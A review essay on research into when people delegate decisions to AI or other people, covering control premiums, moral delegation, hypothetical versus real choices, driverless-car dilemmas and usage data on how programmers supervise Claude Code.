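*The Intrinsic Value of Control* (Bobadilla-Suarez, Sunstein and Sharot, 2016) examined whether people also give up money without noticing, using a task in which skill made no difference. Participants in London chose between two coloured shapes, and the right one won £10. The outcomes were random, so everyone won half the time and a choice was worth £5 on average, but participants believed that a hidden rule made some shapes better. After 120 rounds of practice, they could leave each choice to an adviser whose success rate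 and fee they could see.

Half of the advisers were worth more than £5 after their fee, so the 26 participants should have delegated half the time, but they did so in only about 30% of rounds. They kept 42% of the choices they should have handed over, and handed over only 3% of those they should have kept. On average, an adviser had to be worth £7.53 before a participant was as likely to delegate as not, a premium of £2.53 over the £5 break-even point. Participants put their own success rate at 49.9% on average, so overconfidence was not the reason they delegated too little. Keeping control cost them about £0.55 a round, which is less than the premium because in many rounds it cost nothing.

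Other rounds offered only a choice between losing £10 and losing nothing. People kept these choices just as often, though they might be expected to hand them over to avoid blaming themselves for a loss. The premium was £2.85.

In a second experiment, 25 new participants also estimated how well they had decided when to delegate. Their average estimate was close to the truth, and the researchers conclude that people seem to know that control costs them money. The evidence for this is weaker than the evidence for the premium. An average can be accurate even if most of the individual estimates are wrong, and individual estimates were only moderately related to performance (correlations of about 0.4). Participants also thought there was a rule to find, so some may have given up money because they enjoyed looking for it.

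### People who pay not to choose

When a task involves puzzles or shapes, people may keep control because they enjoy it or because they suspect they would do slightly better than the delegate. In *Choosing (not) to choose*, Freundt, Herz and Kopp (2026) removed the second reason by using two lotteries that each participant liked equally, so that choosing could not bring her a better result. To find these pairs, they had each of their 1,422 online participants make ten choices between two lotteries. One lottery stayed the same, while the top prize of the other went up or down until the researchers knew at what prize the participant would like both equally. They then asked what she would pay to choose between that pair herself instead of leaving the choice to an anonymous stranger.

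On average, participants gave up 5% of the expected value of the lottery to make this choice. Just over half (53.8%) paid to choose, giving up an average of 14%, while 27.1% paid for the stranger to choose, giving up 9%. The other 19.1% were indifferent. The median participant would pay less than 1%, so most of the average came from a minority with strong feelings. The lotteries were about equally attractive, since 49.3% of the participants who kept the choice picked one and 50.7% picked the other.

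People who paid to have someone else choose did not necessarily trust the delegate's judgement, because judgement made no difference in this experiment. They may have disliked choosing or liked leaving things to chance, and Freundt and colleagues cannot tell these motives apart. A usage log would record such people as willing delegators, and a company might wrongly conclude that they trusted its product.

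The premium was about half as large when a coin toss made the decision instead of a person (33 points rather than 67). Among the participants whose choices were most consistent, the coin-toss premium was too small to distinguish from zero. People therefore seem to pay partly to avoid having another person decide for them. A coin is a poor stand-in for an AI system, which can be good or bad at a task, but the result doesn't support the idea that handing a choice to a machine is worse in itself than handing it to a human.

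Freundt and colleagues also compared what people paid with their answers to five established survey measures of autonomy and control. None of the measures predicted the payments, and the strongest correlation was about 0.06. Bobadilla-Suarez and colleagues also found that their questionnaires, including one on how far people feel in control of their lives, did not predict behaviour. Freundt and colleagues suggest that the survey measures capture how much control people think they have, not how much they want. This explanation fits some of the measures better than others, because one of them, the Desirability of Control scale, covers the wish to make one's own decisions. But that scale measures a general attitude, so a weak link to a single act is to be expected.

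### Letting the power company switch off the air conditioning

Some electricity companies pay households for the right to switch off their air conditioners when the grid is under strain. Korting cites a review of 32 such programmes in which participation averaged only 9.4%.

A company can also reduce demand by raising the price. Suppose an hour of cooling is worth $3 to a household. When supply is short, the household will go without cooling whether its contract has the company switch off the air conditioner or charge $3.35 for the hour. Someone who cared only about the result would find the two contracts equally good, but under the second the household switches off the air conditioner itself.

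Korting's experiment imitated this choice with 180 students at Cornell University. They searched grids of letters for hidden words, earned $1 for each word they found, and could pay for 60 seconds instead of 30. The extra time represented the cooling. In the basic version, students had an 80% chance of being able to buy the extra time for $1.25, and otherwise could not buy it. Korting asked them for the highest fixed price they would accept to avoid this gamble.

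For a student who thinks the extra time is worth $2.65, the gamble is as good as a fixed price of

0.8 × $1.25 + 0.2 × $2.65 = $1.53

If she would accept a fixed price of $1.80, she is paying $0.27 to keep the decision. People also tend to give small probabilities too much weight, which would raise the price they accept even if they did not care about control. After allowing for this, Korting found an average premium of $0.29, or 17%.

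The paper gives the premium as 9% to 32%, a range across different tests, not across people. The 9% is what remains of the 17% after subtracting the 8% that students overpaid to avoid a gamble that could raise the price but never lead to a refusal. The 32% comes from a version in which the chance of a refusal doubled to 40%, and it falls to 22% if Korting uses a later measure of what the extra time was worth to each student. Doubling the stakes roughly doubled the premium in dollars but barely changed the percentage.

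The comparison closest to the air conditioning contracts gives a mixed result. Some students faced a price higher than they would pay, so a price rise would have had the same effect on them as a refusal. They still preferred the price rise when the price was only slightly more than they would pay, but valued the two about equally when it was far more. People seem to place little value on an option they know they will never use.

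Korting excluded 137 people for reasons such as failed attention checks or inconsistent answers, which left a careful but unusual group. Unlike the students, real households may also distrust the company, and they can't know in advance how badly they will want cooling on a given afternoon. The 9.4% enrolment rate in these programmes therefore doesn't show how large the control premium is among customers.

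### Objecting to algorithms or to any delegate

People's refusal to hand a decision to an algorithm may have little to do with algorithms if they will also pay to keep the decision from a stranger. Ivanova-Stenzel and Tolksdorf tested this in two laboratory experiments with real payments. One involved hiring, which requires judging other people, and the other involved forecasting, which requires analysis. They also varied the kind and number of decisions that participants could hand over. In both tasks, participants underused both the AI and the human delegate, but they underused the AI less.

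Suppose a manager would earn more by handing over all ten of her hiring decisions. She hands over six when offered an AI and only four when offered a human recruiter. Dislike of algorithms is a poor explanation for the decisions she keeps, because she is at least as reluctant to delegate to a human. Researchers who offered her only the AI would see four refusals and might call them algorithm aversion.

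A wish to decide for oneself is the simplest explanation for reluctance to delegate to either the software or the recruiter, but the comparison does not prove it. The manager might doubt that software understands people, and separately suspect the recruiter of having favourites. Favouritism is less likely to explain the pattern because it also appeared in forecasting, where favouritism is hardly an issue. Overconfidence is harder to rule out, since a participant who knows that the AI does better on average can still believe that she is right about the candidate in front of her. Asking her to estimate her chance of being right on each decision, as Owens and colleagues did with quiz questions, would show how much of her reluctance remains after accounting for her confidence.

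Hüholt and Szech also found that people delegated more to AI than to a person, but the decisions were moral ones, which people may delegate partly to be relieved of responsibility.

Ivanova-Stenzel and Tolksdorf had earlier put a price on this reluctance in *Measuring Preferences for Algorithms* by varying how much people earned for ceding control to an algorithm. If someone hands over a task for an extra 50 cents but not for an extra 20, her price is somewhere in between. Information about the algorithm's accuracy made people more willing to rely on it under some of the payment terms. But the price covers everything a person dislikes about handing over the task, so a second price, for handing it to a human, would be needed to show how much is due to the algorithm.

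*Overcoming Algorithm Aversion* (Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey, 2018) complicates the idea that people mainly want to decide for themselves. It found that people will use an imperfect algorithm if they can modify its forecasts, even slightly. A small correction should not satisfy someone who wants to make the decision herself, and it gives little protection against a bad algorithm, so neither a desire to decide nor distrust explains the result well. People may care less about determining the outcome than about having some part in it. The power to adjust a forecast is close to the "bounded autonomy" that Wheeler and colleagues describe, because the user remains in charge, at least in name. If that is enough for most people, they value full control much less than their refusals suggest.

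Algorithm appreciation is easier to reconcile with wanting to make one's own decisions, because Logg and colleagues studied advice, which leaves the decision with the person who receives it. Someone can value an algorithm's judgement, use it every day and still refuse to let it act for them.

The strongest evidence against a control premium comes from a lottery experiment by Suraci, Cubitt, Starmer and a co-author. Most participants handed over the whole decision from the start, before any good experience could have won them over. Lotteries may be a special case, because few people take pride in choosing one or think the choice reflects on them. In the experiment by Freundt and colleagues, the typical participant would pay almost nothing to pick a lottery. Hiring is different, because a manager may see it as part of her job. The size of the control premium probably depends on the task at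 least as much as on the delegate, so no single percentage will hold for every task and delegate.

### Small sums, short sessions and known odds

The stakes in these experiments were low. A winning bet on the quiz paid $20, Korting's students went home with $14.27 on average, and the online participants choosing lotteries earned a bonus of about £2. The premium for control at higher stakes depends on whether it is a percentage or a fixed amount. At 10%, a traveller would give up $40 to choose a $400 flight herself. If control is worth about a dollar to her whatever she is buying, she will let any useful booking agent choose. In the experiments by Korting and by Bartling and colleagues, the premium appeared to grow with the stakes, but Korting only raised the reward from $1 to $2 a word, so the trend cannot safely be extrapolated to a decision as large as a mortgage.

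The sessions were also short. The quiz experiment lasted about 80 minutes and most students made ten bets, whereas someone with an AI agent may face dozens of small decisions a day. Freundt and colleagues point out that if autonomy is like other goods, one more choice will be worth less to a person who already has plenty. In that case, people who pay to make one choice in a laboratory might gladly give up a choice after making dozens that day.

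Participants also usually knew the odds or had written down their own estimates. They were told an adviser's success rate, and the stranger choosing a lottery had nothing to gain from either option. People who use a shopping agent rarely know how often it makes mistakes or whether the seller has paid for its recommendations. They may keep control out of ordinary caution, which looks like a control premium but should fade once they have reliable information.

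Finally, delegating saved almost no work. The students had to take the quiz whichever way they bet, and participants who left the shapes to an adviser waited about two seconds for an answer. This is good design because it separates the value of deciding from the value of saving effort. But it also removes one of the main reasons to use an AI agent, so we can't predict who will delegate from a control premium alone.

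## Experiments that compare hypothetical, onlooker and real decisions

The donation experiments by Hüholt and Szech, with 5,639 participants in total, directly tested whether people delegate as they say they would. When the decision was real rather than hypothetical, people delegated slightly more often to an AI and less often to another person.

### A donation that is real for some people

By default, $5 would go to the Against Malaria Foundation, enough to buy one child a mosquito net. Participants could instead send $7 to Helen Keller International, enough to give seven children vitamin A. The researchers explained that an independent evaluator ranked both charities among the best places to give, so neither choice was obviously wrong. Only about one in ten real decisions took effect, and none affected a participant's own pay.

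Before choosing, participants could hand over the decision. The researchers randomly gave each of them one possible delegate, either an AI or another participant whose behaviour they would copy. People who delegated avoided the choice and would never learn which charity got the money. Participants knew nothing about how the AI worked. It was a neural network trained on the choices of participants who had decided for themselves, so the two types of delegate would probably have chosen similarly.

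All the decisions in Study 1 were real, and most of the 800 participants were students in Karlsruhe. In a harsher version, some had to decide which of two donation vouchers to destroy. The researchers expected this to increase delegation, especially to the AI, but it made no significant difference.

Study 2 covered 4,839 people in Germany and the United States, and the researchers randomly made the decision real or hypothetical. They later ran a check with 592 Americans, whose decisions were all real. The table shows how many people delegated.

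| Experiment | Decision | To an AI | To a person |
|---|---|---|---|
| Study 1, mostly students | Real | 17.0% | 6.75% |
| Study 2, Germany and US | Real | 29.7% | 15.9% |
| Study 2, Germany and US | Hypothetical | 25.9% | 20.7% |
| Later check, US | Real | 18.6% | 11.0% |

At least 70% of people in every group made the decision themselves, so the results show that people were more willing to delegate to an AI than to a stranger, not that they wanted an AI to make moral choices for them. The share who delegated a real decision to the AI varied by almost 13 percentage points between samples, about three times the difference between real and hypothetical decisions in Study 2.

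With both types of delegate combined, 22.8% of people in Study 2 delegated real decisions and 23.3% delegated hypothetical ones. The rates were close because hypothetical answers understated delegation to the AI and overstated delegation to a person, and the two errors almost cancelled out. This is further evidence that hypothetical bias can run in either direction.

The real and hypothetical versions also differed in procedure. In the real version, participants could click a button to delegate or click "Next" to see the two donations and a 20-second countdown. In the hypothetical version, they said whether they would delegate or decide themselves, knowing they would not have to pick a charity. Delegating therefore spared people a timed decision only in the real version. This was true whether they could delegate to the AI or to a person, so it can't easily explain why delegation to the AI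 rose while delegation to a person fell. But the 3.8-point rise for the AI may not be due to the stakes alone.

### What an odds ratio of 0.60 means

Hüholt and Szech write that delegation to AI was 40% less likely in hypothetical decisions than in real ones, and give an odds ratio of 0.60. The percentages in the table show a much smaller difference, with delegation about 13% lower in hypothetical decisions (25.9%) than in real ones (29.7%).

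The odds of delegating are the number of people who delegate divided by the number who don't. For the AI, they were 0.297 / 0.703 = 0.42 when the decision was real and 0.259 / 0.741 = 0.35 when it was hypothetical. The same calculation for a human delegate gives 0.19 and 0.26. Making the decision hypothetical therefore changed the odds as follows:

AI: 0.35 / 0.42 = 0.83

Person: 0.26 / 0.19 = 1.38 (before rounding)

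Ratio of the two changes: 0.83 / 1.38 = 0.60

The 0.60 ratio compares the change in delegation to the AI with the change in delegation to a stranger. More than half of the effect comes from people being more willing to delegate to a stranger when nothing was at stake. If delegation to a stranger had stayed the same, the ratio would have been 0.83.

The AI's lead over the human delegate was about 14 percentage points when the decision was real and 5 points when it was hypothetical, a difference very unlikely to be due to chance (p < 0.001). The evidence that real stakes increased delegation to the AI itself is weaker (p = 0.036).

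### Relief from responsibility or a better delegate

Hüholt and Szech propose that a real decision burdens people with responsibility, and that an AI offers a convenient way to avoid it. Leaving a moral choice to a stranger looks like evasion. But few people know how good an AI is at such choices, so someone who wants to delegate can persuade herself that it would decide well, and feel that she has done the right thing.

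Participants who delegated felt less responsible than those who kept the decision. On a five-point scale, the gap was 0.76 points when the delegate was a person and 1.00 point when it was an AI. Most of the extra 0.24 points comes from people who turned down the AI, who felt more responsible than those who turned down a person. The researchers' estimates imply nearly equal average ratings among people who delegated, 3.13 with the AI and 3.21 with a person. People who feel less responsible to begin with may also be more likely to delegate.

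The evidence on beliefs is stronger because it compares randomly assigned groups. When the AI was the delegate, people rated its ability to make such decisions at 2.81 out of 5 if the decision was real and 2.63 if it was hypothetical. People rated AI at 2.47 in both cases when the delegate was a person. The researchers conclude that people thought more highly of the AI when they had a reason to.

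The difference in ratings between 2.81 and 2.63 is small (*d* = 0.17). If the ratings follow a bell curve, a randomly chosen person with a real decision would rate the AI higher than one with a hypothetical decision about 55% of the time. The increase in delegation was also small, at 3.8 percentage points. The published averages imply that people who rated the AI one point higher were roughly 19 percentage points more likely to delegate to it. If their beliefs caused this, a 0.18-point rise in ratings would increase delegation by about 3.5 percentage points, close to the observed increase. This doesn't establish that beliefs were the cause, because participants rated the AI after deciding and may have been justifying their choice.

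The reasons people gave do not clearly support the idea that they wanted to escape responsibility. In Study 1, 68 people delegated to the AI and 27 to a person. The researchers asked them to explain their decision in their own words and allowed more than one reason.

| Reason for delegating | To the AI | To a person |
|---|---|---|
| The delegate would decide better | 30 people | 1 person |
| The decision was difficult or unclear | 22 people | 14 people |
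| To hand over responsibility | 13 people | 12 people |
| Too little information | 7 people | 5 people |

About 400 people were offered each delegate, so almost equal shares said they delegated to hand over responsibility. The AI's lead came mainly from people who thought it would decide better. In Study 2, participants who delegated chose their reasons from a list. They selected responsibility more often when the decision was hypothetical, although a real decision should be a greater burden. The researchers suggest that people admit to this motive more readily when nothing is at stake. That may be right, but it makes the theory hard to test, because the researchers could then claim support for it whether or not people reported the motive.

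A simpler explanation is that people care more about the quality of a delegate when the decision is real. If they think that an AI would choose well but a random stranger might not, real stakes would make them more willing to delegate to the AI and less willing to delegate to the stranger, which is what happened. The researchers had expected real stakes to increase delegation overall, and did not predict the fall for human delegates. They suggested afterwards that people feel "if a human decides, it should be me". They also checked whether people had avoided delegating to a stranger because they didn't want to burden them. Telling participants that the stranger had already decided and had nothing more to do barely changed delegation (11.6% instead of 11.0%).

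People rated the same AI more highly when their decision was real. They may have overrated it because that was convenient, or they may have thought harder about what it could do. Paying participants for accurate predictions of the AI's choices would help distinguish these explanations, because self-serving beliefs would then cost them money.

People sometimes avoid information that might trouble them. *Artificial Intelligence in Human Domains* (Hüholt, 2026) describes experiments in which participants saw an AI's decision and could ask for an explanation. Most wanted one, but those keen to protect their existing views were less likely to ask, especially when the AI had disagreed with them. This makes it more plausible that people hold self-serving beliefs about AI, but it doesn't show that such beliefs caused people to delegate the donation.

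### Guilt, blame and delegating again

Tontrup and Sprigman's experiment in *Strategic Delegation of Moral Decisions to AI* gives better evidence that some people delegate to feel less guilty. Participants divided $10 between themselves and someone else, and could have ChatGPT carry out the transfer by sending the recipient a payment code. About 35% used ChatGPT even though it made the experiment take much longer, so they were not doing it to save time.

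People who usually care more about others were more likely to involve ChatGPT. This fits a desire to avoid guilt, since selfish people have little guilt to avoid. It also makes other explanations for the smaller gifts less plausible, because generous people would normally have given more than the rest. A comparison group followed the same procedure with an ordinary computer program instead of ChatGPT, so the researchers could separate the effect of the AI's apparent responsibility from the effect of using any intermediary. People who held the AI more responsible for the transfer were also more likely to use it, although they too may have adjusted their beliefs to suit their choice.

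Other experiments have not found that machines relieve people of responsibility. In Kirchkamp and Strobel's *Sharing Responsibility with a Machine* (2018), participants made a similar decision about dividing money, but made it jointly with either another person or a machine. They felt about as responsible and as guilty with a machine as with a person. However, these participants shared the decision, and people who still have a say may find it harder to disown the result than people who hand the decision over.

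Köbis, Rahwan and colleagues (2025), in *Delegation to artificial intelligence can increase dishonest behaviour*, tested whether people are more likely to delegate when delegating lets them cheat without saying so. Participants saw ten die rolls and earned one cent for each point reported. In one experiment with 801 people, some could leave the reporting to a machine. One version needed an explicit rule for each roll, while another needed only a goal, set on a dial from "maximize accuracy" to "maximize profit". By turning the dial towards profit, participants could get the machine to report false numbers without explicitly telling it to.

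About half of the participants delegated whichever version they were offered, although the researchers had expected the dial to attract more people. Of those who used the dial, only about 15% asked for honest reports, compared with 95% honesty among people who had to report the rolls themselves. The results were nearly the same in an experiment in which people had to delegate. This suggests that the dial did not mainly attract people who already wanted to cheat, because then those who chose to delegate should have been less honest than those who had no choice. Vague instructions seem to have changed what people asked for more than whether they delegated. Participants' answers to questions about guilt and responsibility showed no clear pattern.

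In later experiments, participants did the task themselves and also wrote instructions for a person and a chatbot. When Köbis and colleagues asked how they would prefer to do similar tasks in future, 74% said they would rather do them themselves, both in the die game and in a game about reporting income for tax. Most of those who had cheated said the same. The question was hypothetical, and the people answering it were not those who had chosen whether to delegate, so the result doesn't show that anyone had changed their mind. Writing instructions for ten die rolls also saves little work, and the same people might be happy to delegate a longer task.

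If people delegate to machines to avoid blame, others may blame them anyway. Hüholt and Szech cite an experiment by Feier and colleagues in which onlookers punished people who had delegated to a machine less for a bad outcome than people who had delegated to a human. But in *AI-Induced Human Responsibility (AIHR) in AI-Human teams* (2026), onlookers held a person more responsible for a bad moral outcome when the person had worked with an AI than with another human. In *Does AI and Human Advice Mitigate Punishment for Selfish Behavior?* (2025), participants punished selfish behaviour about equally whether it followed advice from an AI or from a person.

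These experiments differ in how much of the decision the AI made, which may be why their results conflict. They also measure how people judge someone else. Hüholt and Szech cite research by Dong and Bocian in which people attributed more responsibility to an AI for their own misdeeds than for other people's. Delegating may therefore ease a person's conscience without making others blame them less.

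### Cars that sacrifice their passengers

A person's role can also make automation less attractive. *The social dilemma of autonomous vehicles* (Bonnefon, Shariff and Rahwan, 2015) reports six online surveys of Americans about driverless cars that must kill either their passenger or pedestrians. In the first, 76% of 182 people thought it more moral for the car to sacrifice one passenger than to kill ten pedestrians. Approval depended on how many lives would be saved, and in another survey only 23% approved of sacrificing the passenger to save a single pedestrian.

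People preferred to buy a car that would protect them. When they imagined riding with a family member, the median respondent rated the likelihood of buying a car that would sacrifice its passengers to save others at 19 out of 100, compared with 50 for a car that would protect its passengers. In another survey, people divided 100 points between different ways of programming a car. They gave sacrificing the passengers to save ten people a median of 50 points when judging morality and 50 when judging programs for other people's cars, but 33 when considering a car they might buy.

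These preferences are consistent. Suppose an accident involves one passenger and ten pedestrians, and a woman is equally likely to be any of them. She is ten times as likely to be a pedestrian as the passenger, so she is safer if other people's cars protect pedestrians. Her own car's program affects her mainly when she is inside it, so she is safest if that car protects its passenger. If everyone reasons this way, nobody buys the cars that would save the most lives, a situation economists call a social dilemma.

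A law requiring all cars to minimise deaths could solve the problem, but respondents did not want one. Even when the sacrifice would save ten people, average support for the law was below the midpoint of the scale. In the last survey, the median likelihood of buying a driverless car was 59 out of 100 without such a law and 21 with it. Someone can therefore think a machine's behaviour is right and still oppose a rule requiring it. Sagoff's distinction between citizens and consumers doesn't fully explain this, because respondents rejected both the car, as consumers, and the law, as citizens.

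All of these answers were hypothetical, so the gap is between two things the same people said, not between what they said and what they did. The questions were also about how a driverless car should behave, not whether a human should drive instead. In a further survey, people thought self-sacrifice to save pedestrians was about equally moral whether a human driver or an algorithm chose it.

### Who benefits and who bears the result

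People who approved of a self-driving car for others were less keen on it when they became the passenger. Hüholt and Szech argue that people are, by contrast, more willing to involve an AI when they make the decision themselves than when they are onlookers. One explanation for both is that people welcome automation that relieves them of a burden and resist automation that puts one on them. The passenger might die, while the donor avoids a difficult choice that affects children she will never meet.

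The evidence about passengers is more direct, because Bonnefon and colleagues asked the same people about cars for others and for themselves. Hüholt and Szech's study had no onlookers. Even participants whose decision was hypothetical imagined making it themselves, and they too preferred the AI to a stranger. The contrast with onlookers comes from other research, such as Bigman and Gray's, in which people judged whether it was acceptable for a machine to decide. Those participants often compared the machine with a doctor or another professional, not with a random stranger, so the change of role may explain only part of the difference.

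A study by Freisinger and Schneider, which Hüholt and Szech describe, comes closer to isolating the effect of a person's role. It used a fictional decision about layoffs. Decision-makers acting on their own behalf were more willing to delegate to AI than those acting for someone else. When decision-makers acted on their own behalf, the people affected preferred a human. In interviews, the main reason people gave for delegating was to lighten the burden of responsibility. Since the layoffs were fictional, the study does not show what managers would do with real employees.

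In *Adverse reactions to the use of large language models in social interactions*, participants played games for money and handed an average of 41% of their decisions to a language model when the other player could not tell. They expected others to do the same. PsyPost's *Knowing an AI is involved ruins human trust in social games* (2026) describes what appears to be the same research. When participants knew that the other player's decision came from ChatGPT, they trusted and cooperated less, and both sides lost money. They expected the AI to be selfish and unfair.

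People may therefore let an AI act for them while distrusting one that acts for someone else. Survey respondents asked only whether AI should take part in negotiations might be thinking of their own agent or the other party's, so their answers would not show this difference.

### Telling an AI what to do

A person who delegates also has to get the AI to do what she wants. A traveller who asks for the cheapest flight from Melbourne to Washington may end up with a very long layover because she forgot to rule it out. *Should I State or Should I Show?* (Ellis and Huang, 2026) uses this example to introduce an experiment on whether people convey their preferences better by describing them or by making choices.

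In one experiment, 267 Americans chose between 13 pairs of lotteries and then wrote instructions for an AI that would choose between similar lotteries for them. One AI agent received only a participant's earlier choices, and another received only the written instructions. Participants then made 13 new choices, without knowing that the researchers would use these choices to test the agents. Because the agents' decisions could determine participants' bonuses, participants had a reason to write useful instructions.

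The agent given people's earlier choices matched 74% of their new ones, compared with 71% for the agent given their written instructions and 65% for an AI given no information about the person. Two earlier choices were enough to equal the written instructions, provided they were informative. The researchers found similar results with a different AI model.

People found it hard to put their preferences into words, although it was possible to do so. When an AI wrote instructions based on a participant's 13 choices, an agent following them matched 73% of the new choices. The AI's instructions averaged 1,546 characters, compared with 239 for those written by people.

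Choices had the largest advantage among people who broke a standard rule of rational choice. Under this rule, someone who prefers a certain prize to an 80% chance of a larger one should also prefer a 25% chance of the smaller prize to a 20% chance of the larger one, because both chances have been divided by four. Many people switch to the larger prize. Ellis and Huang suggest that such preferences are harder to describe. But some participants may have described how they thought they should choose, then chosen differently. The researchers judged what people wanted by their later choices, so an agent that followed a participant's stated principle more closely than the participant did would have scored lower.

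Participants also had to choose which of the two agents would act for them. Among those for whom one agent did better than the other, 56% picked the better one, which is not significantly more than chance. Most picked the agent they expected to do better, but they often misjudged which one would and overestimated the difference between them. These choices show that people can willingly pick the agent that serves them less well, but not whether they wanted to delegate at all, because they could not refuse both agents in this part of the experiment.

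### Expecting the AI to choose as you would

People may also delegate because they think an AI is more like them than it is. In *Human Misperception of Generative-AI Alignment*, He, Shorrer and Xia (2025) had participants make choices about taking risks, waiting for money, sharing money and playing strategic games. Participants then predicted what GPT-4o, a 2024 AI model, would choose on behalf of a human user, and were paid a bonus for accurate predictions.

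In every problem, the average prediction was much closer to what people chose than to what the AI chose. Cautious participants also tended to expect a more cautious AI than risk-takers did. These differing predictions could not all be right, because everyone was predicting the same average. People with more experience of AI were no more accurate, and the researchers found no sign that experience made them much less likely to expect the AI to choose as they did.

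He and colleagues use a mathematical model to show how this mistake leads to too much delegation. Suppose an AI books the layover that suits the average traveller, which is four hours longer than one particular traveller wants. If the cost to her in dollars is the square of the difference in hours, the AI's booking costs her 4² = $16. She believes the AI's preference is halfway between the average traveller's and her own, so she expects it to miss by two hours, at a cost of 2² = $4. Comparing flights herself would take $9 worth of effort and get her exactly what she wants. She delegates because $4 is less than $9, and ends up $7 worse off than if she had done the work. Booking a flight herself without comparing would be worse than either option if it cost her $25 on average.

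An improved AI can even leave people worse off if they underestimate its errors. Suppose a traveller finds comparing flights too tedious, so she guesses, and usually ends up with a layover five hours from her ideal. She also thinks an AI's errors are half their actual size. If the AI misses by 11 hours, she expects it to miss by 5.5, so she books the flight herself. If a new version misses by nine hours, she expects it to miss by 4.5 and lets it book. The AI's error has fallen by two hours, but her layover is now nine hours from her ideal instead of five.

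## What users of working systems do

Laboratory sessions usually end within an hour or two, and participants know they are being studied. Companies that run software agents and driverless taxis can track for months what people hand over, in jobs and journeys that matter to them. Pollsters have asked about both technologies, so opinion can be compared with use. The two conflict less than the headline figures suggest, mainly because surveys count people while usage records count sessions or rides. A keen minority can therefore produce most of the activity while the majority stay wary.

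### What programmers let Claude Code do

In the records Anthropic studied, the share of Claude Code sessions without any approvals rose from about 20% among new users to over 40% among those who had completed 750 sessions. Experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, in about 9% of turns, compared with 5% for users with around ten sessions. A turn starts when the agent begins working and ends when it finishes, asks a question or the user interrupts it.

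The median turn lasted about 45 seconds and hardly changed over several months. But the 99.9th percentile, which only one turn in a thousand exceeds, rose from under 25 minutes in late September 2025 to over 45 minutes in early January 2026. This increase is a sign of what the most ambitious users were trying, but it doesn't show what the typical user would allow.

The longest turns became somewhat shorter after mid-January. Anthropic suggests that this was partly because the number of users doubled by mid-February, and partly because people returned from holiday hobby projects to more narrowly defined work. Neither explanation would mean that people had become less willing to let the agent run. The earlier rise in turn length is also hard to interpret, since ambitious tasks take longer but a faster model needs less time for the same task. The rise continued smoothly through several model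 releases, which suggests that better software was not the only cause.

The users who reached 750 sessions were unusual. Anthropic published its comparison of users by experience on February 18, 2026, and it covers people who signed up after September 19, 2025. Anyone who reached 750 sessions in that time had averaged about five a day.

### Fewer approvals, more interruptions

Users who stop approving each of the agent's actions also interrupt it more often, which Anthropic attributes to a change in how they supervise it. Suppose an agent is about to delete the wrong file. A new user is asked for permission and refuses. An experienced user, who has turned off permission requests, notices the mistake on her screen and stops the agent. Both users prevent the deletion, but only the second user's action counts towards the interruption rate.

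This explanation fits the figures, but it does not establish that experienced users supervise as closely as before. Suppose each turn brings five permission requests and a new user independently rejects each with a probability of 3%, the overall rate that Anthropic reports. She will reject at least one request in 14% of turns (1 − 0.97⁵). If she also interrupts 5% of turns, she stops the agent by rejection or interruption in about 18% of them. Once she turns the requests off and interrupts 9% of turns, she stops it half as often, even though her interruptions have nearly doubled.

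Many interruptions also have little to do with preventing mistakes. Users most often stopped the agent to supply missing technical context or correct it (32%), but 17% of interruptions came when it was slow, stuck or doing too much, and 7% when the user already had enough help. Experienced users may also attempt harder tasks, which need more guidance. Anthropic sells Claude Code and argues in the same study against rules requiring a human to approve every action, so it has an interest in concluding that users who stop approving actions are still paying attention.

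Records from other companies' products built on Anthropic's models show a similar decline in step-by-step control as tasks get harder. People were involved in some way in 87% of the AI agents' actions on the simplest tasks, such as editing a line of code, compared with 67% on highly complex ones, such as writing a compiler. One likely reason is that people don't want to approve several hundred steps. An AI model made these classifications and sometimes recorded human involvement where there was none, so the true figures may be lower. Only 0.8% of the actions appeared to be irreversible. Therefore, when people let software act alone, they could mostly undo the result, which they could not do with the parole and hiring decisions that pollsters ask about.

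Users also keep some kinds of decision more than others. Anthropic's *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (2026) examined about 400,000 Claude Code sessions between October 2025 and April 2026, and found that people made about 70% of the decisions about what to do and 20% of the decisions about how to do it. A programmer might decide that a website needs a login page and define what counts as finished, then leave the agent to choose the files, code and commands. This is close to the "bounded autonomy" that some respondents described to Wheeler and colleagues.

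Anthropic reports that users reject 39% of the plans Claude Code proposes, thirteen times the rate for individual actions. Someone who approves almost every command without reading it may still study the plan. However, rejecting a plan is not always a refusal to delegate, because the user may only want one detail changed.

In a typical novice's session, the agent took about five actions per instruction, compared with twelve in an expert's. But an expert who specifies exactly which cases a program must handle gives the agent a longer job with fewer important choices, so she may hand over less control than a novice who asks for "something that works". The number of actions an agent takes on its own is therefore a poor measure of how much control its user has given up.

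### What programmers say about autopilot

Users seem more cautious in *Agents on a leash* (2026), a survey by Stack Overflow, the question-and-answer site for programmers. Of 1,100 developers and other professionals, 63% said they rarely or never let agents run entirely on autopilot, and 60% blocked agents from making changes to a system without approval. But the share using agents at work had almost doubled in a year, from 31% to 59%.

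The two findings can easily both be true, because 63% is a share of people and Anthropic's 20% to 40% are shares of sessions. Among 100 programmers, for example, 63 might let agents run without approval in 5% of their sessions and the other 37 in 60%. If everyone had the same number of sessions, 25% of all sessions would run without approval. If the 37 each had three times as many sessions as each of the others, the figure would rise to 40%, although the programmers would still give Stack Overflow the same answers.

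"Autopilot" may also mean something different from turning off approvals. A programmer who turns off approvals but watches the agent work and can stop it at any moment could reasonably answer that she never lets it run on its own, though Anthropic would count her session as fully auto-approved. Conversely, someone who approves every request without reading it can truthfully say that she blocks unapproved changes.

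The 63% who would rarely or never let agents run alone may also include people who don't use agents. SecurityBrief's *Workplace AI agent use rises, but oversight stays key* (2026) describes the figure as a share of respondents, 41% of whom did not use agents at work. If all the non-users answered "never", they would account for 41 of the 63 points. The other 22 points would come from the 59% who did use agents, which means 37% of users would rarely or never let them run alone. The figure for users could be anywhere from 37% to well above 63%, depending on who answered the question.

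The sample was also not random. Stack Overflow's *Human input needed* (2026) was an open invitation on the company's blog, which asked readers whether they were "still" keeping a human in the loop or had moved on to overseeing a bot. People with strong views about agents, whether enthusiasts or sceptics, were probably more likely to respond. The wording makes close control sound old-fashioned, so if anything it should have encouraged respondents to overstate how much autonomy they gave their agents.

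Anthropic has published one figure that counts people instead of sessions. In it, 62% of Claude Code users had at some point started the mode that skips approvals or clicked "don't ask again" for commands. This too is compatible with the survey, because someone who has done it twice in a year would answer "rarely". But compatible results don't confirm each other. To test whether programmers do what they say, a researcher would have to ask a group of users how often they turn off approvals and then check those users' logs.

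### Newer records from other coding agents

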